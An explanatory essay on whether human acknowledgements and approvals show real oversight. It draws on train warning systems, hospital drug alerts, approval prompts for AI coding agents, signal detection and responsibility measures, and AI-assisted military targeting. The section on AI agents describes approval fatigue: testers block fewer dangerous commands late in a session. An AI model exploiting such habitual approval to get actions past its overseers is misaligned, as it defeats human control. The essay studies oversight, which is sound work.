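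| SN109 | Red | Horn | 0.65 seconds | Put the power back on, then raised it to maximum |

After the single yellow signal, a driver would normally start slowing down to stop at the next signal, but this driver let the train coast at just under 40 mph. About two seconds after he cancelled the warning horn for the red signal, he was accelerating. He applied the emergency brake 36 seconds after selecting full power, and five seconds later the trains collided at a combined speed of 130 mph. He had acknowledged every warning, so an inspector who checked only that would have found nothing wrong.

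### One horn and one button

The horn sounded the same for a double yellow, a single yellow and a red, and the driver silenced it with the same button each time. A double yellow may require no braking, depending on the train and its speed, while a red requires a stop. The railway had also extended the system to some speed restrictions and level crossings, partly in response to earlier accidents. The disc on the desk turned black and yellow at SN63 and looked the same after the next two warnings, so it did not help the driver tell them apart either.

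A press is evidence that the driver took in the warning only if a driver who has taken it in is more likely to press than one who has not. In terms of odds:

odds after the press = odds before × P(press if he took it in) ÷ P(press if he did not)

A train driver who knows that the signal is red will press the button to acknowledge the horn because he wants to control the braking himself. A driver who thinks the horn refers to a speed sign will also press it, because he does not want the train to stop. If both kinds of driver press it 99 times in 100, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and an investigator cannot tell from the press which kind of driver was in the cab.

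Other drivers' habits suggest that an automatic acknowledgement is hard to tell from an attentive one. In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers, and 56% said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once, though most of these had done it only a few times. In a small sample of recordings, drivers pressed the button before the horn sounded in seven of eleven cases, probably because they had seen the magnet on the track. When drivers waited for the horn, they took 0.60 seconds on average, so the 0.65 seconds at SN109 was an ordinary response. Drivers accelerated after five of the eleven warnings, which McLeod and colleagues consider mostly legitimate. Neither the quick press at SN109 nor the acceleration that followed would have stood out in a routine check of the recorder.

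The same researchers cite incident data for 1996 to 2002, in which drivers most often passed a red signal because they had failed to respond to an earlier caution. These drivers had correctly cancelled the warning but misread the situation. The researchers also quote Vaughan, a railwayman turned author, on the 1930s system from which AWS descends: "No-one ever thought that the driver would ignore the warning."

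### What the driver may have believed

Lord Cullen, who chaired the official inquiry, had no doubt that the driver believed he had a signal to proceed. He blamed the poor view of signal SN109 and bright, low sunlight, but said he could not fully explain the driver's actions. SN109 had an unusual shape, with the red light off to one side, and other drivers had passed it at red before. This driver had been qualified for just over a month and had driven out of Paddington 20 times. On 19 of those trips, his signal on SN109's gantry was green, and on the other, SN109 changed from red to green as he approached.

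Stanton and Walker think the driver formed the mistaken belief earlier, since he had already failed to slow down after the single yellow signal. They propose three errors, each of which made the next more likely.

The first was a loss of activation, meaning he forgot something he had known a moment before, in this case that SN87 had been yellow. He had learned to use a second device, the Driver's Reminder Appliance, whenever he passed a single yellow. Pressing its button lights a red lamp and cuts off the engine's power until the driver releases it. He had used it consistently on the way into Paddington that morning but did not use it at SN87.

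The second was a mode error, a mistake about what state the train was in. The train was coasting, as it would have been with the reminder set, so he may have assumed he had set it. When he found that the engine still gave power, he could have concluded that the last signal had not been a caution.

Finally, he may have attributed the horn at SN109 to the wrong thing, a mistake Stanton and Walker call a data-driven activation error. A triangular speed-restriction sign stood under a bridge just before the signal. Such signs set off the horn at about a thousand places on the network. This one did not, but a driver who thought it had would have had no reason to look for another cause.

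The driver died, so nobody can confirm this account, but the timings fit it fairly well. Stanton and Walker estimated response times from published figures for hearing a sound, identifying something by eye, reaching and pressing. A response that includes identifying the signal behind the horn and reaching for the button would take about 1.2 seconds, close to the driver's first response. Without those two steps, it would take 0.64 seconds, close to his second and third. They infer that he had stopped reacting to the horn and begun to anticipate it.

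A fast acknowledgement alone does not show that the driver ignored the signal, because he could have already read it and been resting his hand on the button. But a train at 38 mph takes about eleven seconds to cover 200 yards, and SN109 was visible for only eight seconds, so on these rounded figures he may have acknowledged the warning before he could see the red light.

### Why doctors override drug alerts

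When a doctor orders a drug, hospital software may interrupt her with a warning about an allergy, a dose or another drug the patient is taking. She can change the order or override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

These high override rates don't necessarily mean that doctors ignore warnings. In the studies that checked overrides against patients' charts and medical guidelines, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Doctors often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers usually judged overrides of allergy warnings appropriate, but for warnings about kidney function the share ranged from 27% to 87.5%. All five studies that examined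 harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

Even doctors who often override alerts may usually be right to do so. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. Many of the inappropriate overrides exposed patients to serious risks, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

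But an appropriate override does not show that the doctor read the alert, because a doctor who dismisses every alert unread will be right whenever the alert was unnecessary. Similarly, the college operator would usually be right if she cancelled everything.

People seem less likely to accept an alert when they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who accepted fewer than 1% of warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted more of the reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, but for each extra reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance was also lower when the same reminder was repeated for the same patient, but it did not clearly differ with the number of patients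 a clinician saw. The study compared clinicians with one another, so it does not prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance.

### What a response time can show

Because a click reveals so little, researchers have measured how long alerts stay open, known as dwell time. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed more than 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Prescribers closed 67% of the alerts about inpatients in under three seconds, and 26% in under two. Elias and colleagues excluded warnings about drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and most of the alerts they timed concerned missing information or forgotten tasks.

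A short dwell time can rule out any step that takes longer. One common alert at Duke used 36 words to warn that nobody had entered the patient's dosing weight. Reading it takes about nine seconds at an ordinary speed of four words a second. A doctor who closed it in two seconds did not read it through that time, and she certainly did not look up the patient's weight before closing it.

She may still have understood the alert. If she had seen the same one every day for a year, she could have recognised it from the first few words. She may also have known about the problem before the alert appeared. Elias and colleagues accept that people who closed alerts quickly might have taken in the message, but they think habit explains many of the alerts closed in under two seconds.

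Another quick response is to decide that an alert can wait. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described getting alerts on opening a patient's chart. The clinician had opened it "with a very specific goal", and updating the patient's resuscitation status was not a priority at that point. Someone who responds this way has judged the alert's timing but has not necessarily considered its content. Experts can therefore have good reasons to be quick, but their speed is not evidence that they are right. In the automation bias experiment, wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists.

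A long dwell time is even harder to interpret, because a doctor may leave an alert open while she answers the phone. Elias and colleagues discarded every dwell time above ten minutes for this reason, but they could not detect an interruption of 40 seconds. Alerts about patient safety stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the rest. Doctors may have taken the safety alerts more seriously, but these alerts were also rarer, more likely to require typing, and possibly harder to understand. The study did not establish whether spending longer on an alert led to better care.

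Critics of health insurers and armies also cite reviews that lasted only seconds. Their argument is strongest when they can name something the reviewer had to do and show there was no time to do it. The college operator had enough time in twelve seconds to look at one still image, but probably not enough to find the man on another camera and follow him.

What a person does after closing an alert can be better evidence that they took it in. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that doctors opened when they chose to. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of all the alerts, including 17 of the 31 (54.8%) that recommended a medication but only 28.1% of those that gave information. Opening the record shows that the doctor knew which patient the alert concerned and wanted to know more, which a click on "accept" does not. Failing to open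 it proves less, because some information requires no action.

### Measuring alert fatigue

Researchers seldom measure alert fatigue, though people often blame it for careless clicks. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Most reported how many alerts appeared or how often people accepted or overrode them, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

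A high override rate can have causes other than fatigue. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than other types, even though they overrode some other types more often overall. If fatigue were the only cause, we would expect similar override rates for every type. The doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. If so, showing them fewer alerts might not help much, and explaining the danger more clearly might help more.

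Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other causes. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. Applying it would take a lot of work, because someone has to determine the right response to each alert, but it would distinguish a doctor who has become careless from one who has become quick.

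At Duke, a new alert asked doctors to explain what they would do about a patient's high blood pressure. Doctors spent a median of 10 seconds on it for the first two months, then 6 seconds from then on. They may have become fatigued, or they may have learned where the options were on the form. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that clinicians did not accept fewer of them over time. The two results do not contradict each other, because the alerts and clinics were different. Neither study measured whether the responses stayed appropriate.

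### Approval prompts from AI agents

AI agents that write software now produce a similar stream of requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these prompts and that manual review "can become habitual". Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93% from the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

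A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped paying attention. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts are for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would also approve.

According to a write-up by Hyrax, human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as the session went on. This suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise and that the decline came from a change in the testers.

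We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much an approval should raise our confidence that a command is safe. If people approve about 97% of safe commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.1. Late in a session, when people approve about 95% of dangerous commands, the multiplier falls to about 1.02, so an approval gives almost no extra reason to think a command is safe. The estimate combines ordinary users with testers, so the exact numbers may be off.

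Anthropic published its comparison to explain why it was making automatic review the default for most plans. It also reported that teams using automatic review produced about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial reason to prefer the result. Still, its account of human approval resembles what train drivers said about their button.

The users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which set out what it intends to do before it starts. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual commands by reflex. But plans also give people more to disagree about, and a user may reject one just to ask for a small change. Still, because users often reject plans, their approval of one carries more information than their approval of the fiftieth command.

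### Making an acknowledgement prove more

An acknowledgement shows that somebody used the account. If its time is reliable, it can also prove that the person skipped a step that would have taken longer than they took to respond. It proves that the person understood the alert only if somebody who had not understood it would probably have responded differently.

Some organisations have little reason to check whether people read the alerts they acknowledge. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators counted an alert as a success if it worked as designed and helped the hospital to follow regulations or respond to safety incidents. The people who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve patients' outcomes. A log of acknowledgements for alerts that nobody read could satisfy the administrators without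 helping patients.

The most promising change is to ask for a response that depends on the content of the alert. In *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, McLeod, Walker and colleagues mention an experimental warning system that in effect required the driver to say which signal was coming. They discuss it as a way of keeping drivers alert, but a correct answer would also be evidence that the driver had read the signal. Suppose a driver must choose between double yellow, single yellow and red. If a driver who has read the signal always answers correctly, and one who has not picks at random, a correct answer triples the odds that the driver read it. Three correct answers in a row multiply the odds by 27. Real guesses would not be random, because a driver could always choose the most common signal. A correct "red" would therefore be stronger evidence than a correct "double yellow".

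A wrong answer would be the most useful. A driver who believed he had a signal to proceed at SN109 might have given one, and the system could then have kept the brakes on. But he would have had to answer after the signal came into view, which is later than drivers usually press the button.

Different alarms for different dangers would also help. Trains in Queensland still give drivers the same sound and display for every restrictive signal, including red. In 2025, *Automatic warning system alert limitations*, from Australia's transport safety investigator (ATSB), warned that drivers could become habituated to the alarm. The railway had adjusted the volume of its warnings and improved its training, but the investigator found that this did not solve the problem. It closed the issue as "not addressed" because installing a modern replacement across the region's whole network will take decades.

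Hospitals have tried making alerts harder to dismiss. At Duke, inpatient alerts that required a typed reply or a choice from a menu took a median of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for those a doctor could accept with one click. Part of the difference is the time it takes to type. A written reason is better evidence that the doctor took in the alert if it mentions something particular to the patient, but choosing "will monitor" from a menu can become as automatic as clicking "accept".

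A stronger obstacle can change what people do without making them think. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a scheme in which doctors who wanted to repeat a laboratory test had to telephone the laboratory. They overrode only 3% of the alerts, and the scheme avoided about $184,000 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time. For the other 97% of alerts, some doctors may have accepted that the test was unnecessary, while others may just not have wanted to call. Such obstacles can also delay treatment, so they suit rare and serious alerts better than routine ones.

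Removing unnecessary alerts avoids that problem. IU Health, an American hospital system, cut its alerts sharply, and Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns* reports that clinicians then spent longer reading those that remained. They also noticed when an alert kept appearing for no good reason and needed to be reviewed.

The college could fairly easily make its acknowledgement more informative. Its software could show the picture without the label "long gun" and ask the operator to mark the object and type what she thinks it is. "Tripod, surveyor" would be much better evidence than "Acknowledged" that she had taken in the alert, and if the college kept the image, an investigator could compare her answer with it. Her answer still would not show that she can recognise a gun when there is one. The college could find that out only by testing her on cases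 with known answers.

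## What agreement rates and measures of human influence can show

An organisation that has never tested its operator on known cases may still have her agreement rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that she accepts. Suppose three reviewers each review the same 1,000 alerts, of which 950 are genuine and 50 are false. Anna accepts every alert. Boris rejects 50 at random. Clara also rejects 50, and 40 of the alerts she rejects are false.

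| Reviewer | False alerts caught, of 50 | Genuine alerts wrongly rejected, of 950 | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 100% | 95% |
| Boris | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95% | about 90% |
| Clara | 40 | 10 | 95% | 98% |

Boris and Clara have the same agreement rate, so nobody could tell which was which from a log of approvals and rejections. Their dwell times might not help either, since Boris could leave each alert open for a minute. Anna is right more often than Boris because most of the alerts are genuine, even though her log looks the most suspicious.

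*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends that organisations check how often reviewers reject or correct a machine's output, and that they examine individual cases as well. It warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. For example, Boris could easily override the machine more often if his employer demanded it.

### Sensitivity and threshold

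Psychologists have used signal detection theory since the 1960s to measure separately how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence she wants before she acts. An agreement rate mixes the two together.

We can model a reviewer's impression of how likely each alert is to be false as a point on a scale. False alerts tend to land higher than genuine ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Her threshold is the point above which she rejects an alert.

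*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. In the case of alerts, the calculation needs the share of false alerts that the reviewer rejects (her hit rate) and the share of genuine alerts that she rejects by mistake:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(wrong-rejection rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Clara rejected 80% of the false alerts and about 1.05% of the genuine ones, so her sensitivity is 0.84 − (−2.31), or about 3.15. Boris rejected about 5% of each kind, so his is zero. The calculation clearly distinguishes Clara from Boris, but only because we know which alerts were false. An employer would need a way to find that out, such as planting test cases.

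Anna's decisions don't show whether she could have told genuine alerts from false ones. She rejected nothing, so both her rates are zero, and the formula can't be calculated because z of zero is infinite. A common remedy is to add one half to each count of rejections and one to each total. This gives Anna a sensitivity of about 0.94, but only because the numbers of genuine and false alerts are unequal. With equal numbers, it would be zero.

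A careful reviewer's threshold for rejecting an alert should depend on how common false alerts are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Clara sees 19 genuine alerts for every false one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should reject an alert only when the evidence she sees is at least 19 times as likely with a false alert as with a genuine one. If letting a false alert through is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine one, the threshold falls to 1.9.

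Suppose a reviewer pays attention but has poor information, with a sensitivity of 1, and the two mistakes are equally bad. She would almost never see evidence strong enough to justify a rejection, so on average she would reject fewer than one alert in 1,000. Even though she considered every case, she would have about an even chance of finishing all 1,000 with a log identical to Anna's.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) takes a stricter view of people who supervise software agents, holding that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing, whatever the official process is. This is too strong as a claim about what the operator is doing. It also ignores sample size, because a machine that errs once in 1,000 cases has about a 60% chance of making no errors in 500. The rule is much better as a test of whether the review is useful. The attentive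 reviewer with poor information catches almost nothing, so her employer should give her better information or stop relying on her. The same work proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's error rate, but Boris would pass that test because both rates are 5%. It also calls for measuring how many planted faults a reviewer catches, which Boris would fail.

### How well people tell good advice from bad

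Clara is unusually good at telling when the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Putting those averages into the formula gives a sensitivity of about 0.43, much closer to Boris's than to Clara's. This figure is rough because it pools different people and tasks.

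Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this by combining decisions that people had made without AI. The arrangement was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Agreement is also better evidence of the person's own judgment here, because she has not seen the AI's answer.

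The improvement came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, partly because people tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. An organisation that mainly wanted accurate decisions might adopt it, but one that wanted people to catch the AI's errors might not.

Recommendations can also change how much evidence a reviewer needs without affecting her accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people in the UK judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They were about as accurate as people without AI and no better at telling real themes from false ones. But they needed less evidence to say a theme was present, and adding explanations appeared to lower this threshold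 further. Participants who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI, though they took longer over each decision.

Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but this knowledge did not affect their thresholds. The tasks were word puzzles, and the participants were members of the public. If the same thing happened to the college operator, she would start to see guns on weaker evidence, and a count of her correct decisions might not reveal it.

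### Measuring influence with entropy

A reviewer needs to be able to affect the outcome as well as tell good alerts from bad ones. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to monitoring, does not cover the reviewer's influence on the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure this influence in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. By "responsibility" they mean a person's causal share in what happens, which may differ from her duties or legal liability.

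Their measure uses entropy, the amount of uncertainty about an outcome before we see it, in units called bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits because we can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. For outcomes with probabilities p:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Learning one thing can reduce our uncertainty about another, and the size of the reduction is called mutual information. If we know what the machine recommended, for example, we can usually make a better guess about what the operator did. Douer and Meyer look at the uncertainty that is left:

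responsibility = H(outcome, given the machine's variables) ÷ H(outcome)

The machine's variables are what it measured, what it concluded and which action it selected. The person scores 0 if these variables always determine the outcome, leaving no uncertainty, and 1 if they provide no information about it.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that detects objects and labels each one "target" or "noise", meaning something that resembles a target but that it should not attack. An operator sees the label, has some independent information, and decides whether to engage. One object in five is a target. Given that rate and the harm from each kind of mistake, the machine should label an object a target only if the evidence is at least about 2.7 times as likely to come from a target as from noise. The operator starts from the same standard, then lowers it when the label is "target" and raises it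 when the label is "noise".

Suppose the machine has a sensitivity of 2 and the operator has a sensitivity of 1. Their formulas then give these results for 1,000 objects:

| Machine's label | Operator engages | Operator aborts |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 178 | 15 |
| Noise | 7 | 800 |

The operator engages 185 of the 1,000 objects, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.69 bits. Once we know the machine's label, only about 0.13 bits remain. Her responsibility is therefore 0.13 ÷ 0.69, or about 0.19.

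The operator agrees with the machine in 978 of 1,000 cases, even though the model assumes that she is perfectly rational and uses everything she knows. Alone, the machine would attack 139 targets and 54 other objects. With her, it attacks about 138 targets and 47 other objects. Seven fewer mistaken attacks could matter a great deal, but the score does not measure whether her small share of the outcome was valuable.

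With the same costs and the same proportion of targets, her score falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as sensitive. Her score is close to 100% if she is three times as sensitive as the machine. When the two are equally sensitive, her score is about 40–60% if both are accurate and 60–80% if both are poor, because she has little reason to change her mind when the machine is poor.

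Douer and Meyer conclude that human responsibility "is often low, even when major functions are allocated to the human". They say that simplistic demands to keep a human in the loop may be "misleading and futile". The calculations support this when the machine is much better than its operator. They cannot show how often that is true in practice, because Douer and Meyer chose the sensitivities themselves.

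Two other results are less intuitive. First, an operator in the loop and one on the loop can have the same score, because the model omits time and assumes that each makes a deliberate choice about every object. This is hard to reconcile with Baum and Laux's point that the two arrangements produce opposite results when the operator does nothing. Second, a person has more influence when she and the designers want different things. If the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator but their thresholds differ by more than a factor of ten, her score rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, because she has reason to distrust its recommendations.

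### Measured and felt responsibility

The model describes an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared it with 60 students acting as quality inspectors. Each factory item appeared on the screen as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green square showed a machine's independent classification of the item. The researchers controlled each student's sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Each student completed 50 practice trials and 50 scored trials with each of two machines, then answered questions about their contribution.

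| Student's sensitivity | Machine's sensitivity | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except when students with low sensitivity used the better machine. These students had nearly four times the influence recommended under the model because they relied too much on their own judgement of the rectangles. Student and machine together reached a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so the students would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Using measured responsibility to judge oversight would have ranked these students above others who made fewer mistakes by deferring more.

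A second experiment gave 30 students with low sensitivity two equally sensitive machines. One used the same threshold as the students, while the other rarely missed a defect but wrongly flagged 65% of the good items. Measured responsibility was 43% with the first machine and 85% with the second, compared with the model's predictions of 12% and 73%. As the model predicted, the students relied less on the machine whose threshold differed from theirs.

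Students' feelings of responsibility tracked their influence quite well, with a correlation of 0.94 between average felt and measured responsibility across the six combinations of student and machine. But a statistical analysis suggested that students based these feelings mainly on how good they thought the machine was, and less on how much they had contributed. The students also got immediate feedback on every trial, which a real operator may never get.

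### Random reversals and perfect machines

A simpler example shows more clearly that a person can influence decisions without exercising judgement. Suppose a machine recommends approval in half of cases and refusal in the rest, and a reviewer reverses one recommendation in ten by rolling a ten-sided die. Her final decisions are also evenly split, so their entropy is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, 0.47 bits remain, so her responsibility, the ratio of the two, is 0.47. If the machine is wrong in a tenth of its approvals and a tenth of its refusals, a reviewer who reverses exactly those recommendations also scores 0.47.

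A reviewer scores zero on this measure of human influence when we can predict her decisions perfectly from the machine's. A careful reviewer of a machine that is always right scores zero because she agrees every time, and so does someone who approves everything unread. A reviewer who reverses every recommendation also scores zero, although she changes every outcome.

The score also depends on which cases we count. If we count only the 1,000 alerts that Boris and Clara reviewed, and the machine's output was the same each time, we can't tell from that output which alerts they rejected, so both score 1. For a more useful figure, we would have to include cases where the machine raised no alert.

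Douer and Meyer can fairly reply that their ideal operator does not choose at random, and that they set out to measure causal contribution, not the quality of someone's reasoning. But they also offer the score as a measure of how meaningful human involvement is, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. The case of the careful reviewer casts doubt on this premise, because she would have stopped an error if the machine had made one. The score averages over the cases that occur, while the tracking condition proposed by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also covers what would have happened in other cases.

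A cheese factory in Israel provides a real example of a zero score. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an alert there that signals when a milk container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About 99.975% of the alerts are correct, but about once a month a faulty sensor signals that one of the 30 containers is empty when it still holds milk, and flushing it ruins the milk.

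The operator can remember roughly when each container was filled, and operators estimated that their guesses were right 90% of the time. Even if he believes that a container still has milk in it, the alert has a 99.8% chance of being right. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels on average, so pressing the button when in doubt costs an average of about 11 shekels. Climbing up to look causes a delay that costs 750 shekels if the alert was right. His best policy is to obey every alert, so his responsibility is zero.

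The researchers asked five people at the factory about an imagined case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The factory's control-room operator thought the imagined operator had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The other four, including the chief financial officer and the quality manager, held him fully or almost fully responsible. Douer and colleagues describe these answers as anecdotal.

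The shift supervisor's complaint was reasonable, though, because the calculation compared only two options, flushing the container and climbing up to inspect it. In the imagined case, the operator could also have called the supervisor who had filled the container half an hour earlier. At the average cost of a mistaken flush, a quick call is worthwhile if the operator has doubts and the call costs less than about 11 shekels. Including the call could give the operator a score above zero, so the result depends partly on which options the researchers include.

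*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a measure that doesn't reward random reversals. It measures how much better decisions could be if someone who already had the AI's predictions also learned what the human had decided. Boris's rejections add nothing, because an alert he rejects is no more likely to be false than any other. Of the alerts Clara rejects, 80% are false, so using her decisions would raise correct outcomes from 950 to 980 in 1,000. This comes closer to measuring a useful contribution, but the careful reviewer of a perfect machine still scores zero, and calculating the score again requires someone to know the right answers.

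### The model's assumptions, and single decisions

The responsibility model requires the person and the machine to behave consistently, so that long-term averages describe both accurately. But people learn and get tired, and the testers who reviewed an AI agent's commands blocked fewer dangerous ones later in a session. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score separately for different periods. The model also leaves out how long a decision takes, so it cannot show whether an operator had time to think.

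The weapon example also assumes that the operator is rational and knows how accurate the machine is, that the evidence follows bell curves, and that she and the machine get their information from unrelated sources. At the college, the operator looks at an image from the same camera the software used. The same shadow is likely to mislead her, so her real contribution could be smaller than the model predicts.

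An investigator usually wants to know about one decision, which an average over many decisions cannot show. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person rather than the machine. The other compares the expected value of the person's action with that of the best action available, given what the person knew.

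In their example, a machine reports a danger, and on that evidence alone the chance that the danger is real is 72%. The operator's own observation suggests it is only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, with 79% of the information coming from the operator. She rejects the alert, and the danger turns out to be real. Her decision still gets the highest score for reasonableness, because rejecting the alert was clearly the better choice on the evidence she had.

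This would protect a careful operator from blame for bad luck if investigators could reconstruct what she saw. But the score measures only her action, on the assumption that she combined the evidence correctly. An operator who had the same evidence on her screen but rejected the alert without looking would get the same score.

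## Can people check AI-generated military targets?

An officer who approves an air strike usually knows the target only from what appears on a screen. To refuse a bad target, she needs some sign that it is bad while she can still act on it. The hotline workers in Allegheny County could compare a wrong risk score with what the caller had said, but an officer working through a list that software helped compile may have no such independent information.

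### Three cases from before modern AI

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, mistook it for a fighter, and some reported that it was descending towards the ship. Later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The crew had largely correct data, but such data is not much use to people who are too hurried or frightened to take it in.

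Stanislav Petrov had the opposite problem on 26 September 1983, when he was the duty officer at a Soviet missile warning centre. Satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. He was far from certain, and similar reasoning might fail another time, but his reasons came from outside the system that raised the alarm, so he could weigh them against its warning.

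During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had classified the friendly aircraft as a missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They received no working identification signal from the aircraft and had poor communications with units that could see more of the sky. They trusted the classification and had very little other information to check it against.

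### Lavender in Gaza

In an article for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) described Lavender, software that had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants whom the army could kill. Abraham's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers identified only by initials (+972 Magazine, 2024), said that early in the war, officers treated Lavender's results as if a human had made the decision.

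According to an extract published in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why the machine had chosen someone or examining the raw intelligence. One source said he and his colleagues normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army reportedly allowed this even though it knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

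A check of the target's sex would catch few of those errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 100 are not militants, and 90 of those 100 are men. A reviewer who checks only sex catches ten errors and approves the other 90, so the error rate among the people she approves falls only from 10% to about 9%. A male civilian with the same name as a militant would pass. Twenty seconds may be enough to establish someone's sex, but it is not enough to read the intelligence behind the machine's choice, so the short review time supports the more serious allegation about what officers left unchecked.

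The Israeli military disputed this account, and Fortune (2024) reported its denial alongside the claims. The military called Lavender "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, a reply that Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) examines in detail. It also said its analysts must independently examine each target. The Conversation quotes that statement alongside a source who said reviewing every target was not feasible.

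Both accounts describe a machine that aggregates data, which, as Opinio Juris points out, is different from analysing it. It is unclear whether anyone analysed the data before a target reached the team that carried out the strike. The military described its rules, while the officers described their practice, so they could both be telling the truth. Only the army's own review records could show how often officers followed the rules.

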